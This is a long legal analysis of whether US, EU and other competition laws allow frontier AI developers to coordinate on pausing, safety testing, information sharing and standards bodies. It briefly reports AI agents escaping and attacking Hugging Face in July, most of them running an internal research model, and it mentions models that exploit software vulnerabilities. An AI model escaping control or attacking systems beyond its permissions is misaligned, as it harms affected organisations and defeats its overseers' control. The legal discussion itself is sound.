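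O'Keefe's route would require a court to accept that AI engineers are a profession in the relevant sense, but they have no licence and no body with comparable authority over them. A body controlled by the developers would not be enough, since a judge would see its rules as an agreement among companies. The condition about output is an even bigger problem for a joint pause, because halting training or releases affects output directly. The route fits a rule about how engineers should build models much better than a rule about when companies may release them.

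Courts have come closest to accepting safety as a defence in its own right in cases about professional rules. The American Medical Association had declared it unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors, and in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983) the appeals court in Chicago allowed it to defend the boycott on the basis of concern for patients. The Association had to show that its concern about unscientific treatment was genuine and objectively reasonable, that this was its main motive, and that less restrictive measures would not have been enough. It still lost, partly because it had no evidence that educating the public would not have worked. The Association wanted to protect patients who were choosing between treatments, so the case offers little guidance on protecting bystanders.

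### No ruling on AI yet

No court has decided whether a safety agreement among AI developers is illegal per se, or whether preventing a catastrophe counts as a benefit under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks that a formal agreement to pause risks per se treatment, and that a court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight doubts that even a compelling safety justification would save an agreement that a court had classified as a naked restraint. Lawrence, who has worked in antitrust enforcement, expects a safety agreement to be lawful. They disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind.

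The precedents favor the pessimists if developers only promise each other to stop. *Professional Engineers* is a close precedent, and *Alston* suggests that the current Court still stands by it. Lawrence's position is much more plausible when the developers are doing real safety work together and an early release by one of them would undermine that work. A judge could then reasonably apply the rule of reason. The developers would still have to prove that the pause benefits AI buyers, even if they agreed to it mainly for everyone else's sake.

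## Which designs of a joint pause carry the most legal risk?

In 2023 two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme called "Coordinated Pausing". Felstead considers it the most developed plan for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
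3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models and research.
4. During the pause, the developers study the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

A developer can take the first two steps on its own. The legal difficulty starts at step three, where a developer whose own models have passed every test stops work because a rival's model failed. To find out which of its models are "similar", it also has to learn a lot about the rival's model. Staying silent about related research is a separate restraint, and it could keep useful findings from outsiders who are building defences.

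### Four versions of the scheme

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise the pause. Felstead (2025) graded the antitrust risk of each in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

Under voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and no law compels them, but they face public pressure to stop. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, because there is no agreement. He also expects public pressure to achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. That may be right, but developers may also have seen little use for a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues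 that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, so developers would have had little to do with the extra time. Public pressure might achieve more after a serious incident.

In a pausing agreement, developers contract with each other to have a third party run the tests, to notify the other signatories of any failure, and to pause until they reach the thresholds. Felstead's warning about the per se rule applies most directly to this version. He also quotes a Justice Department manual on criminal cases, according to which the agreement itself is the offence and the government need not prove that anyone acted on it. By that logic, developers could break the law on the day they sign, even if no model ever fails a test. A private plaintiff would still need to show an actual or threatened loss.

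Under the mutual auditor design, each developer hires the same outside auditor to test all its frontier models. Each developer promises the auditor that it will pause if one of its own models fails, or if the auditor reports that another company's model has failed. The developers sign nothing with each other. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct contract, but the promise to pause over another company's failure still works like a joint restriction. That promise could also supply the link between competitors that courts look for when companies deal through an intermediary.

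If the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion, Felstead thinks the developers would have an arguable case for the rule of reason. He compares them to businesses such as sports leagues, which need common rules to offer their product, but AI developers can sell their models without any. These developers would do better to argue that the pause is narrow, since it starts only after a failed test and covers only similar models.

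Finally, a law can require the pause, which removes the antitrust problem because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, for example, making companies use all their computing power to run models, leaving none for training new ones. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei considers regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

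A company's own policy can turn into an agreement when the company carries it out. OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence (which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead points out that OpenAI can stop competing by its own decision, but it can hardly assist a rival that hasn't accepted the help. OpenAI expects to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and in each of these one competitor would be agreeing to stand aside for another.

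### What a developer can do alone

The main proposals of 2026 are milder than a full halt. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Holland & Knight identifies four kinds of limit that developers might coordinate under his plan: capability checkpoints, caps on training compute (the computing power used to train a model), limits on training runs, and limits on using AI to improve AI. Amodei also wants evaluators embedded in each company, whom he calls the key to verifying any of the other commitments.

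Embedded evaluators are the easiest of these designs for a company to adopt alone. Anthropic did so without waiting for other developers, and Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Even a proven agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators would be hard to attack, because it wouldn't harm customers. But the evaluators have had less access than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers don't give them the full access of an employee because they have intellectual property to protect. A company that makes such a promise on its own can also weaken it without another company's consent.

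A capability checkpoint requires a developer to meet a condition before continuing. In Holland & Knight's example, if a model can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would need certain alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. A developer can impose such a rule on itself, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic's policy already requires additional safeguards when its models reach set thresholds. A rival's promise to follow the same rule removes the fear of losing customers because of it. A joint checkpoint is still fairly defensible if each developer can proceed as soon as it has its certifications.

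Developers can also delay a training run alone, at least for a while. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a post in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large phase of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It is doubtful that any company would accept a six-month delay alone. Anthropic has warned that a pause by one developer would mainly change which developer leads.

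A cap on training compute depends much more on what rivals do, because a developer that caps itself alone probably falls behind. A common cap looks like a production quota. It limits an input instead of the product, but that distinction may not help the developers defend it. When durum wheat was scarce, American macaroni makers agreed to use only half durum in their pasta to hold down the price of durum. The Federal Trade Commission issued an order against them, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld it in 1965. AI developers could say they have no such aim, although a joint cap would also reduce what they spend on chips.

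Limits on using AI to improve AI are hard to check. Amodei models such a speed limit on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. A developer could therefore put little trust in a rival's promise without an evaluator inside the rival's company.

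Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow down but suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. One company can lawfully do this alone. If several agreed to do it, customers would lose a finished product, which is easier to prove than the loss of a model nobody has trained. Withholding capabilities from the public would also do little about accidents inside the companies. Holland & Knight reports that about 95% of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face were running an internal OpenAI research model.

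### A 90-day pause, clause by clause

Suppose that three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign this agreement:

1. The pause begins when any party's model breaks into a test network without human help in more than a fifth of its attempts.
2. For 90 days, all three stop training and releasing models at least as capable as the one that failed.
3. The developer whose model failed tells the other two within 24 hours.
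4. An outside auditor runs the tests and checks that all three have stopped.
5. A party that breaks the pause pays $1 billion to each of the others.

Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Felstead replies that commitment, notice, verification and consequences for defection also establish the existence and terms of an anticompetitive agreement. Making the contract more reliable for the developers therefore leaves a plaintiff with less to infer about whether they agreed and to what.

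The trigger ties the pause to a particular danger. Alder can't call a halt merely because Birch is about to launch something better, and the developers can show a court why they stopped when they did. But a written common threshold also shows that they decided together when to stop. Each developer would take less legal risk by publishing its own threshold and halting its own work when its own model crosses it. However, Alder may then raise its threshold when Cedar pulls ahead.

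The 90-day halt carries the most legal risk. If Alder's model fails, Alder has an obvious reason to stop, but Birch and Cedar stop for the same 90 days even if their models have no such fault. Because they stop too, Alder can admit a failure without losing customers to them. That is a large part of why the pause would work, but it also makes the pause an output restriction. The fixed length adds to the legal risk. If Alder repairs the fault in 20 days, customers wait another 70 for no safety reason, and if the repair takes 200 days, the pause ends too early.

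Alaga and Schuett avoid the fixed length by letting developers resume when they reach safety thresholds. The risk would be lower still if Birch and Cedar each tested its own models for the same fault and held back only those that had it, until it had repaired them itself. Alder would then have to accept that a rival with a sound model may overtake it.

A longer pause also increases the damages. Suppose the three companies have 50 million American subscribers who pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that the pause made the service 5% less valuable for three months. The loss would be $150 million, and treble damages would be $450 million. Each company would be liable for the whole sum if the others couldn't pay.

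Another difficulty is that other developers have not signed the agreement. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. A pause by Alder, Birch and Cedar alone would instead give his institute 90 days to catch up. The three companies would therefore be tempted to pressure outsiders, for example by refusing to supply companies that keep training, and a plaintiff could then also accuse them of a boycott.

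Without notice from Alder, Birch and Cedar would not know when to stop or what fault to look for. But a private message from Alder, followed the next day by simultaneous halts at Birch and Cedar, is strong evidence of an agreement. Birch and Cedar would also learn from the message that Alder's next release will be late. That is competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as prices, costs or release dates, that would help rivals align their conduct. Alder could instead announce publicly which test its model failed, without giving a launch date or suggesting what others should do. It would have to leave out details that might help attackers, so Birch and Cedar would learn less than from a private message.

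The auditor in this agreement tests the models and checks that nobody cheats, and its test results start the pause. The checking makes the promises believable, but it also resembles how some cartels have worked. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped run a European cartel in industrial chemicals. It processed the members' sales figures and kept the original agreements in its safe. Alder, Birch and Cedar would be safer if each hired its own embedded evaluators, who would publish their findings and never tell another company to stop.

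Rivals would then have to trust evaluators they did not choose. The American Conservative, which is hostile to Amodei, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. It also objects to the evaluation group METR because a co-founder of one of METR's funders works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Companies usually pay their own auditors, so the payment doesn't prove that Accenture will be lenient, but a rival could reasonably want a second opinion before relying on its report.

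The penalty deters cheating only if it is larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection, so better verification allows a smaller penalty. If an early release would earn Cedar $1.5 billion and the auditor would catch it three times out of four, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion, which is exactly what Cedar would owe the other two. If the auditor caught only a third of violations, the penalty would have to exceed $4.5 billion.

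Competitors who fine each other for producing too much will find it very hard to give a court an innocent explanation. The fine may also be uncollectable. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), the Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions despite his claim that the sale was part of a scheme to keep onions off the market, but it indicated that courts would not enforce a bargain if doing so would carry out the restraint that antitrust law forbids. If the pause is illegal, Birch probably can't sue Cedar for breaking it. It would be safer for Cedar's evaluator to publish the violation and let customers, staff and regulators react as they like. That will deter Cedar much less if its customers mainly want the best model.

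If the developers adopt all five substitutes, they replace their contract with three public policies and evaluators who would report a breach. Alder can see that Birch has stopped and can lawfully decide to stop as well, but it has no assurance about what Birch will do next month. This could sustain a pause of a few weeks after an alarming incident, when each company has its own reasons to stop, but probably not a pause of a year, because the reward for breaking away keeps growing. If the developers want to keep one joint clause, a common test carries the least legal risk. They should give up the penalty and the common pause length first.

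### Would a different description help?

Bergmayer criticized the developers for presenting their plan as slowing down instead of as shared safety protocols. The wording matters early in a lawsuit, when the judge has little else to go on. Amodei used both descriptions. He wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, which is close to what Bergmayer recommends. But he also wrote in bold type that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and argued that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plaintiff would quote that phrase to show that the companies expected to keep their customers while improving their products more slowly.

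OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver to discuss it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Amodei, who did ask for a waiver, may have had different conversations in mind, since discussing how to test a model carries much less legal risk for developers than discussing when to stop training one.

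The subscribers might have sued even if the plan had used Bergmayer's wording. According to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, their lead lawyer objects even to self-interested companies controlling safety protocols through private agreements.

Later in a case, an agreement's terms matter more than its label. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar sign a "shared safety protocol" and Birch passes every test in it after ten days. The protocol is a common standard if Birch can then release its model, with any delay a by-product of the testing, but it is a joint pause despite its name if Birch has to wait until Alder is ready. Bergmayer's advice is therefore most useful before the developers settle their terms, because a plan that starts from safety tests is more likely to let Birch release its model without waiting for the others.

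## May rival developers share safety tests, incident reports and standards?

Frontier developers can cooperate on safety by warning each other about attacks, testing each other's models or writing a common standard, all without agreeing on when to train or release a model. A court would normally judge these activities under the rule of reason, because none of them limits output by itself. Most of the legal risk comes from what rivals learn about each other while cooperating and from how the group treats companies outside it.

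### Technical facts and business plans

Suppose a developer finds a series of prompts that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and sends the prompts to two rivals. The rivals can try the prompts on their own models and fix any model that fails. They learn almost nothing about what the sender will charge or when it will launch its next model. But if the sender tells them its next model won't be ready until June, a rival that was hurrying to launch in March can take its time, spend less on computing or raise its price.

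Sharing a launch date might do more for safety than sharing test prompts, because a rival that knows the date can feel less pressure to rush. But antitrust courts distrust exchanges of such information because they can reduce the pressure to compete.

Companies can violate Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), oil companies shared details of what they paid their professional staff. The federal appeals court in New York revived an employee's lawsuit, partly because the companies met regularly to discuss the data, which were current, detailed and kept secret from the employees.

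The main official guidance on sharing safety information is about computer security. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission assured companies in their April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that antitrust law was not a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. They consider why companies share information, what kind it is, and whether the exchange is likely to harm competition. One of their examples is a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a piece of malicious software. A company can use a signature to block an attack, but not to work out a competitor's prices, output or business plans. The agencies worry more about companies sharing current and future plans than historical facts.

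In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a proposal from the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research for the energy industry. The Institute wanted energy companies to exchange security practices and known vulnerabilities, and perhaps later live data about attacks. The Department responded with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. It had no objection as long as the participants kept to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation. In 1998 it had cleared similar exchanges about the Year 2000 computer bug, but warned companies not to use them as a cover for agreeing to avoid certain suppliers.

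AI developers can rely on this reasoning when they share attack methods, but it applies less well to weaknesses in their own models, because those are products they sell, while the energy companies' weaknesses were in computers they used. A developer that warns rivals that its unreleased model can break into a bank's network also tells them roughly how good its next product will be at programming. The energy companies' ban on discussing future product innovation would probably prohibit that warning. Similarly, a legal analysis on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, compares incident reports and model vulnerabilities to cybersecurity information, but treats talks about capabilities, release timing and training investment as a greater antitrust risk.

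The 2014 statement has weakened somewhat with age, since the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines behind it in 2024, although the head of the Antitrust Division still pointed to it in September 2026. It also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, but a 2015 statute exempts some sharing of cyber threats. The agencies' distinctions suggest roughly these risks for AI developers:

| Information | What a rival could do with it | Antitrust risk |
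|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards | Repair its own model | Very low |
| Signs of an attack, such as the attackers' network addresses | Block the same attackers | Very low |
| The technical cause of a past incident | Look for the same fault in its own systems | Low |
| A method for testing dangerous capabilities | Run the same test | Low |
| Test results for a released model | Compare the model with its own | Low |
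| Test results for an unreleased model | Estimate the strength of the next product | Moderate to high |
| The size of the next training run | Adjust its own investment | High |
| A planned release date | Decide whether it needs to hurry | High |

A developer can reduce the risk further by reporting an incident to a government authority instead of its rivals. The authority can warn everybody about the fault without passing on the developer's plans. OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation among rivals on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). US airlines send flight data to a joint Federal Aviation Administration safety programme, which conceals each airline's identity before others see the results. An airline can learn that pilots often approach a certain airport too fast without learning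 which competitor employs them. AI developers would be harder to disguise because there are so few of them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Frontier developers already have a permanent channel for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons. The Forum spent about a year working on the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers.

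The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards and detecting attacks. A member that learns about a flaw in a rival's model may check its own model for the same flaw, but may not use the information in a sales pitch.

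Members may use the information in developing their models, for example to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. This use is harder to police, because the engineers who do this may also be building the next commercial product, and they can't easily forget what they have read about a rival's capabilities. It would be safer for a member to give reports about capabilities only to safety staff who take no part in product planning.

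The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, as well as improved safety protocols. It says the Forum's legal and technical systems ensure antitrust compliance, but doesn't explain how. Felstead noted in 2025 that the Forum had published very few details of the mechanism, so outsiders can judge the arrangement's written limits better than how it works in practice. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers, which would also help it answer any complaint that its six members keep security information from their competitors.

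In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported a more commercial use of the Forum. The three companies were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Technical signs of such copying resemble the threat signatures in the 2014 statement, but developers who share them are also protecting their lead over rivals. Each developer should decide for itself whether to close a suspicious account, because the Justice Department's 1998 warning about agreements not to deal would apply to a shared list of customers that none of them would serve. Ten days after Bloomberg's report, the Antitrust Division's acting head said that his team discussed information sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust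 chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

### Testing a rival's model

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards that would otherwise have interfered with the tests. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

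This kind of exercise carries little antitrust risk. Both companies already sold access to the models, and anyone could read the findings, so neither gained private information about the other's plans. Customers also learned something about the models' quality that the seller might not have told them.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided sharing unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators. An ordinary commercial wish to keep future products from competitors would also explain it, even if sharing them were legal. Felstead also expects more legal doubt about deeper collaboration that includes access to unreleased models and private safety research.

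Companies planning a merger face a similar problem, because they have to examine each other's secrets while they are still competitors. They often use a "clean team" of outside advisers and staff with no role in pricing or sales, who see the data and pass on only what the decision requires. AI developers could do the same when they test each other's models. The testers could report every fault to the model's owner, but tell their own employer only about faults it should look for in its own models. They could keep the scores secret until the model's release. The testing company would then learn less about its rival but could still repair its own models.

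### The three-company talks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed more than testing in 2026. Working groups from the three companies had met repeatedly since July to discuss a safety standards body, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), a Hong Kong news report of 14 September. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported that the talks started before Amodei published his essay. A plaintiff can use these dates to argue that the public posts of 12 September followed private discussions. But a meeting about standards is evidence of a deal on pace only if the participants also discussed pace.

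By mid-September the companies had published no joint text on the scope or duration of the talks, and had not said whether they would exchange test results or whether they were discussing a joint pause, according to Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report. The press accounts describe no antitrust precautions, such as lawyers in the room or a list of forbidden subjects, though the companies may well have had both. Publishing an agenda could help the companies, because a court examining a later slowdown by the three rivals will want to know what their working groups discussed.

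In late September, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to set up the authority themselves, on the model of FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

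FINRA is a poor legal precedent for a body without government oversight. US law requires most brokers to join it, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. Even a regulated exchange can break antitrust law if it treats an outsider unfairly. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that securities law did not protect the Exchange from antitrust liability, because fair procedure would have served its purposes just as well. The AI companies would have no comparable statute to invoke.

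The companies could point to the White House accord of 29 September, whose signatories "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this sentence might in effect give Amodei the antitrust waiver he wanted. The sentence would help the companies explain why they met, but it gives them no immunity.

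### When a standard shuts others out

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steelmakers used a safety standard to exclude a competitor. The National Fire Protection Association was voting on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its electrical code, which many builders followed whether or not it was law. The steelmakers recruited 230 people to join the Association, spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel, and told them where to sit and how to vote. The proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390.

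The steelmakers had technically followed the Association's rules and claimed that plastic conduit was dangerous in a fire. A jury nevertheless found they had unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded the plastic maker $3.8 million before trebling. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Justice William Brennan wrote that a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". He accepted that such agreements can benefit competition if experts judge the products on their merits and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

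An AI standard could exclude competitors in a less obvious way. Suppose a standards body requires every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. The rule makes sense for safety, but a company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers users need to run the model themselves, can't take them back. Companies that only sell access to their models would comply easily and lose some competitors. A court would want evidence that the danger is real, that independent experts helped write the rule, and that a company with open weights could satisfy it another way, perhaps by passing stricter tests before publication.

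The harm is greater when members also control something that outsiders need. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners alleged that a trade association had denied it a seal of approval and that gas companies would not supply gas to burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed. An AI standards body would create a similar problem if members that own data centres refused to rent computing power to developers without its certificate.

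Open participation lowers the risk, but the steelmakers won their vote because almost anyone could join. A standards body therefore also has to limit how many votes one commercial interest can control, give reasons for its decisions and hear appeals. It should keep companies from judging their competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a company that made boiler safety devices helped draft an official reply from the Society that made a competitor's device appear unsafe. The Supreme Court held the Society liable, even though the executive had used its name to benefit his employer.

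These safeguards would partly address the objection of Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", as quoted in The Indian Express. Three founders can invite others to join, but newcomers will have little influence if the founders have already written the first standard and kept most of the votes.

Voluntary adoption also reduces the antitrust risk, because a developer that rejects the standard can still sell its models and customers can still buy them. But a nominally voluntary standard can be compulsory in practice, as the plastic conduit maker discovered when builders followed the code. Voluntary standards are also weaker for safety, because the most careless developer is the most likely to ignore them. A government can make the standard compulsory without involving the developers in a boycott.

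### A standard that delays every release

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three invented developers, replace their 90-day pause with a promise to pass a common test before each release. The test takes 45 days. If it replaces 30 days of testing that each company used to do alone, customers wait 15 days longer. The added delay might be even shorter if a company can prepare its launch while the test is running.

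That comparison matters because the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission judge an agreement by comparing competition under it with competition without it. A plaintiff could show that customers wait 15 days longer. The developers could answer that the common test gives customers better information about safety, and that each company still chooses when to submit its model and may release it as soon as it passes. The developers would have a decent chance of winning under the rule of reason if the extra time came from the work the test requires.

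The details of the test could still turn it into a pause. If the body tests one model at a time, Birch may have to wait for Alder's test to finish, and can guess Alder's release date from Alder's place in the queue. The body should therefore test models in parallel and keep submissions secret. A vote to extend the test to 180 days just as Cedar prepares a much stronger model would look like an attempt to stop Cedar, unless a newly discovered danger took that long to examine. The members should also avoid a common release date. In the 1969 case about pollution controls, the government alleged that the carmakers had agreed to install new devices only on a uniform date, so that no company could win customers by being early.

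The question is harder when a model fails the test. If Birch may still release its model without a certificate, the test mainly informs customers. But if Birch has promised not to release it, the three companies have agreed to keep a type of product off the market. That agreement protects outsiders more, but the developers would need much stronger evidence of danger to defend it.

### Project Glasswing

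Anthropic limited access to a powerful model without setting a standard. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept it from the public and formed Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies that includes Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and JPMorganChase. Members may use the model only to find and fix weaknesses in important software, and they share what they learn.

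Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, that this arrangement may violate Section 1. Google can use the model to secure its browser before smaller competitors secure theirs, and CrowdStrike gets a similar head start over smaller security firms. Singh sees a possible group boycott, in which members jointly deny outsiders something they need, and she worries that "best practices" agreed in private could become barriers to entry. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members, and she finds the criteria for choosing members unclear. She also recalls that OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but the large-scale harms it feared did not appear when the model came out.

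The best reply is that Anthropic chose its own customers. Since *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court has generally allowed a company to decide alone whom to deal with. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), it held that the per se rule against group boycotts requires an agreement among direct competitors. If Anthropic drew up the list alone, the members accepted access to a product without agreeing with each other to keep it from anyone. Anthropic also had no general duty to give its competitor OpenAI access to its best model. If Anthropic's realistic alternative was to give nobody access, Glasswing increased the use of the model. Outsiders also benefit when a member repairs software that everybody uses.

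This reply answers most of the boycott claim, provided that the members had no say in who else could join. It does less to address concerns about the information members exchange, since some of them compete in cloud computing, browsers and AI itself. Under the 2014 reasoning, they can safely share a vulnerability and its repair, but not their plans for products built on the model. Singh proposes that the group ask for a business review letter that limits the information it exchanges, the length of exclusive access and the use of the model in commercial products. The Justice Department issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. These limits would be useful even if Glasswing is lawful without them, because the members' head start becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts.

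The answer would change if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to restrict their strongest models to the same list of customers, because together they would be limiting what the public can buy from either company.

### Where doubt starts

The law clearly permits developers to share attack methods and fixes, report incidents to the government, publish their tests and examine each other's released models. They can also write a standard that others may help shape and are free to ignore. The law is less clear when a company receives private information about a rival's unreleased model, or when a common standard determines whether a member may sell a model.

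Some of the most urgent warnings concern unreleased models. Tests confined to public models would have missed the internal OpenAI model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. A developer whose unreleased model is involved in such an attack can still quickly tell its rivals how the agents escaped and how to block them. It should leave out the model's other capabilities, when the model will be ready and whether rivals should wait.

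## Would European, British and other competition laws allow it?

The waiver that Amodei wants from Washington would cover only American law. The European Union, Britain, China and Japan apply their own competition laws to agreements that affect their markets, wherever the companies are based. A joint pause that Congress exempted could still be illegal in Europe.

### An American exemption in a European court

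The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a very similar problem in a 1988 case about wood pulp. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had accused American, Canadian and Finnish producers of coordinating the prices they charged European paper makers. The Americans belonged to an export association that a 1918 US statute exempted from the Sherman Act, and they argued that Europe should respect the exemption. The Court replied that the statute allowed them to form an export cartel but did not require it, so they could have obeyed both legal systems by competing. EU law applied wherever the producers had made their agreement, because they had carried it out by selling in Europe.

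A waiver for AI developers would also permit an agreement without requiring one. An American law that ordered all of them to pause would give them a much better defence, since they would have had no choice.

Companies that pause are selling less in Europe, so the wood pulp reasoning doesn't fit perfectly. But the Commission can also act against foreign agreements that have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. In *AI & Antitrust*, the fullest analysis of AI cooperation under European law, Hua and Belfield (2021) expect most agreements between leading developers to meet this test, because the market is global. An agreement to delay a release clearly would, but a cap on training affects European customers only months later, when a better model isn't released, so a lawyer could dispute whether the effect is immediate.

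The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. A developer with sales of $50 billion could owe $5 billion. If it ignored an order to end the agreement, the Commission could add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. European customers can also sue, but only for their actual loss, not treble damages.

### What Article 101 forbids

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint cap on training compute would limit technical development and investment, and a joint delay of finished models would limit production.

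The second paragraph of Article 101 makes a forbidden agreement automatically void, without a prior decision by the Commission. Under the invented 90-day pause between Alder, Birch and Cedar, Birch could not collect its $1 billion from Cedar in a European court. The rest of a contract can survive if a court can separate it from the forbidden clauses, so a promise to share test methods might remain binding.

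The distinction between object and effect resembles the American choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason. If an agreement restricts competition by object, the Commission doesn't have to prove that it did any harm. Hua and Belfield put output restrictions and payments to a competitor for delaying its product launch in this category. They cite a 2008 judgment about Irish beef processors, who had far too many slaughterhouses and planned to cut their capacity by a quarter. Those who stayed in business would compensate those who left. The Court of Justice held that this was a restriction by object, although the processors wanted to rescue an industry in crisis. Companies can still try to justify such an agreement under the third paragraph, which the per se rule wouldn't allow.

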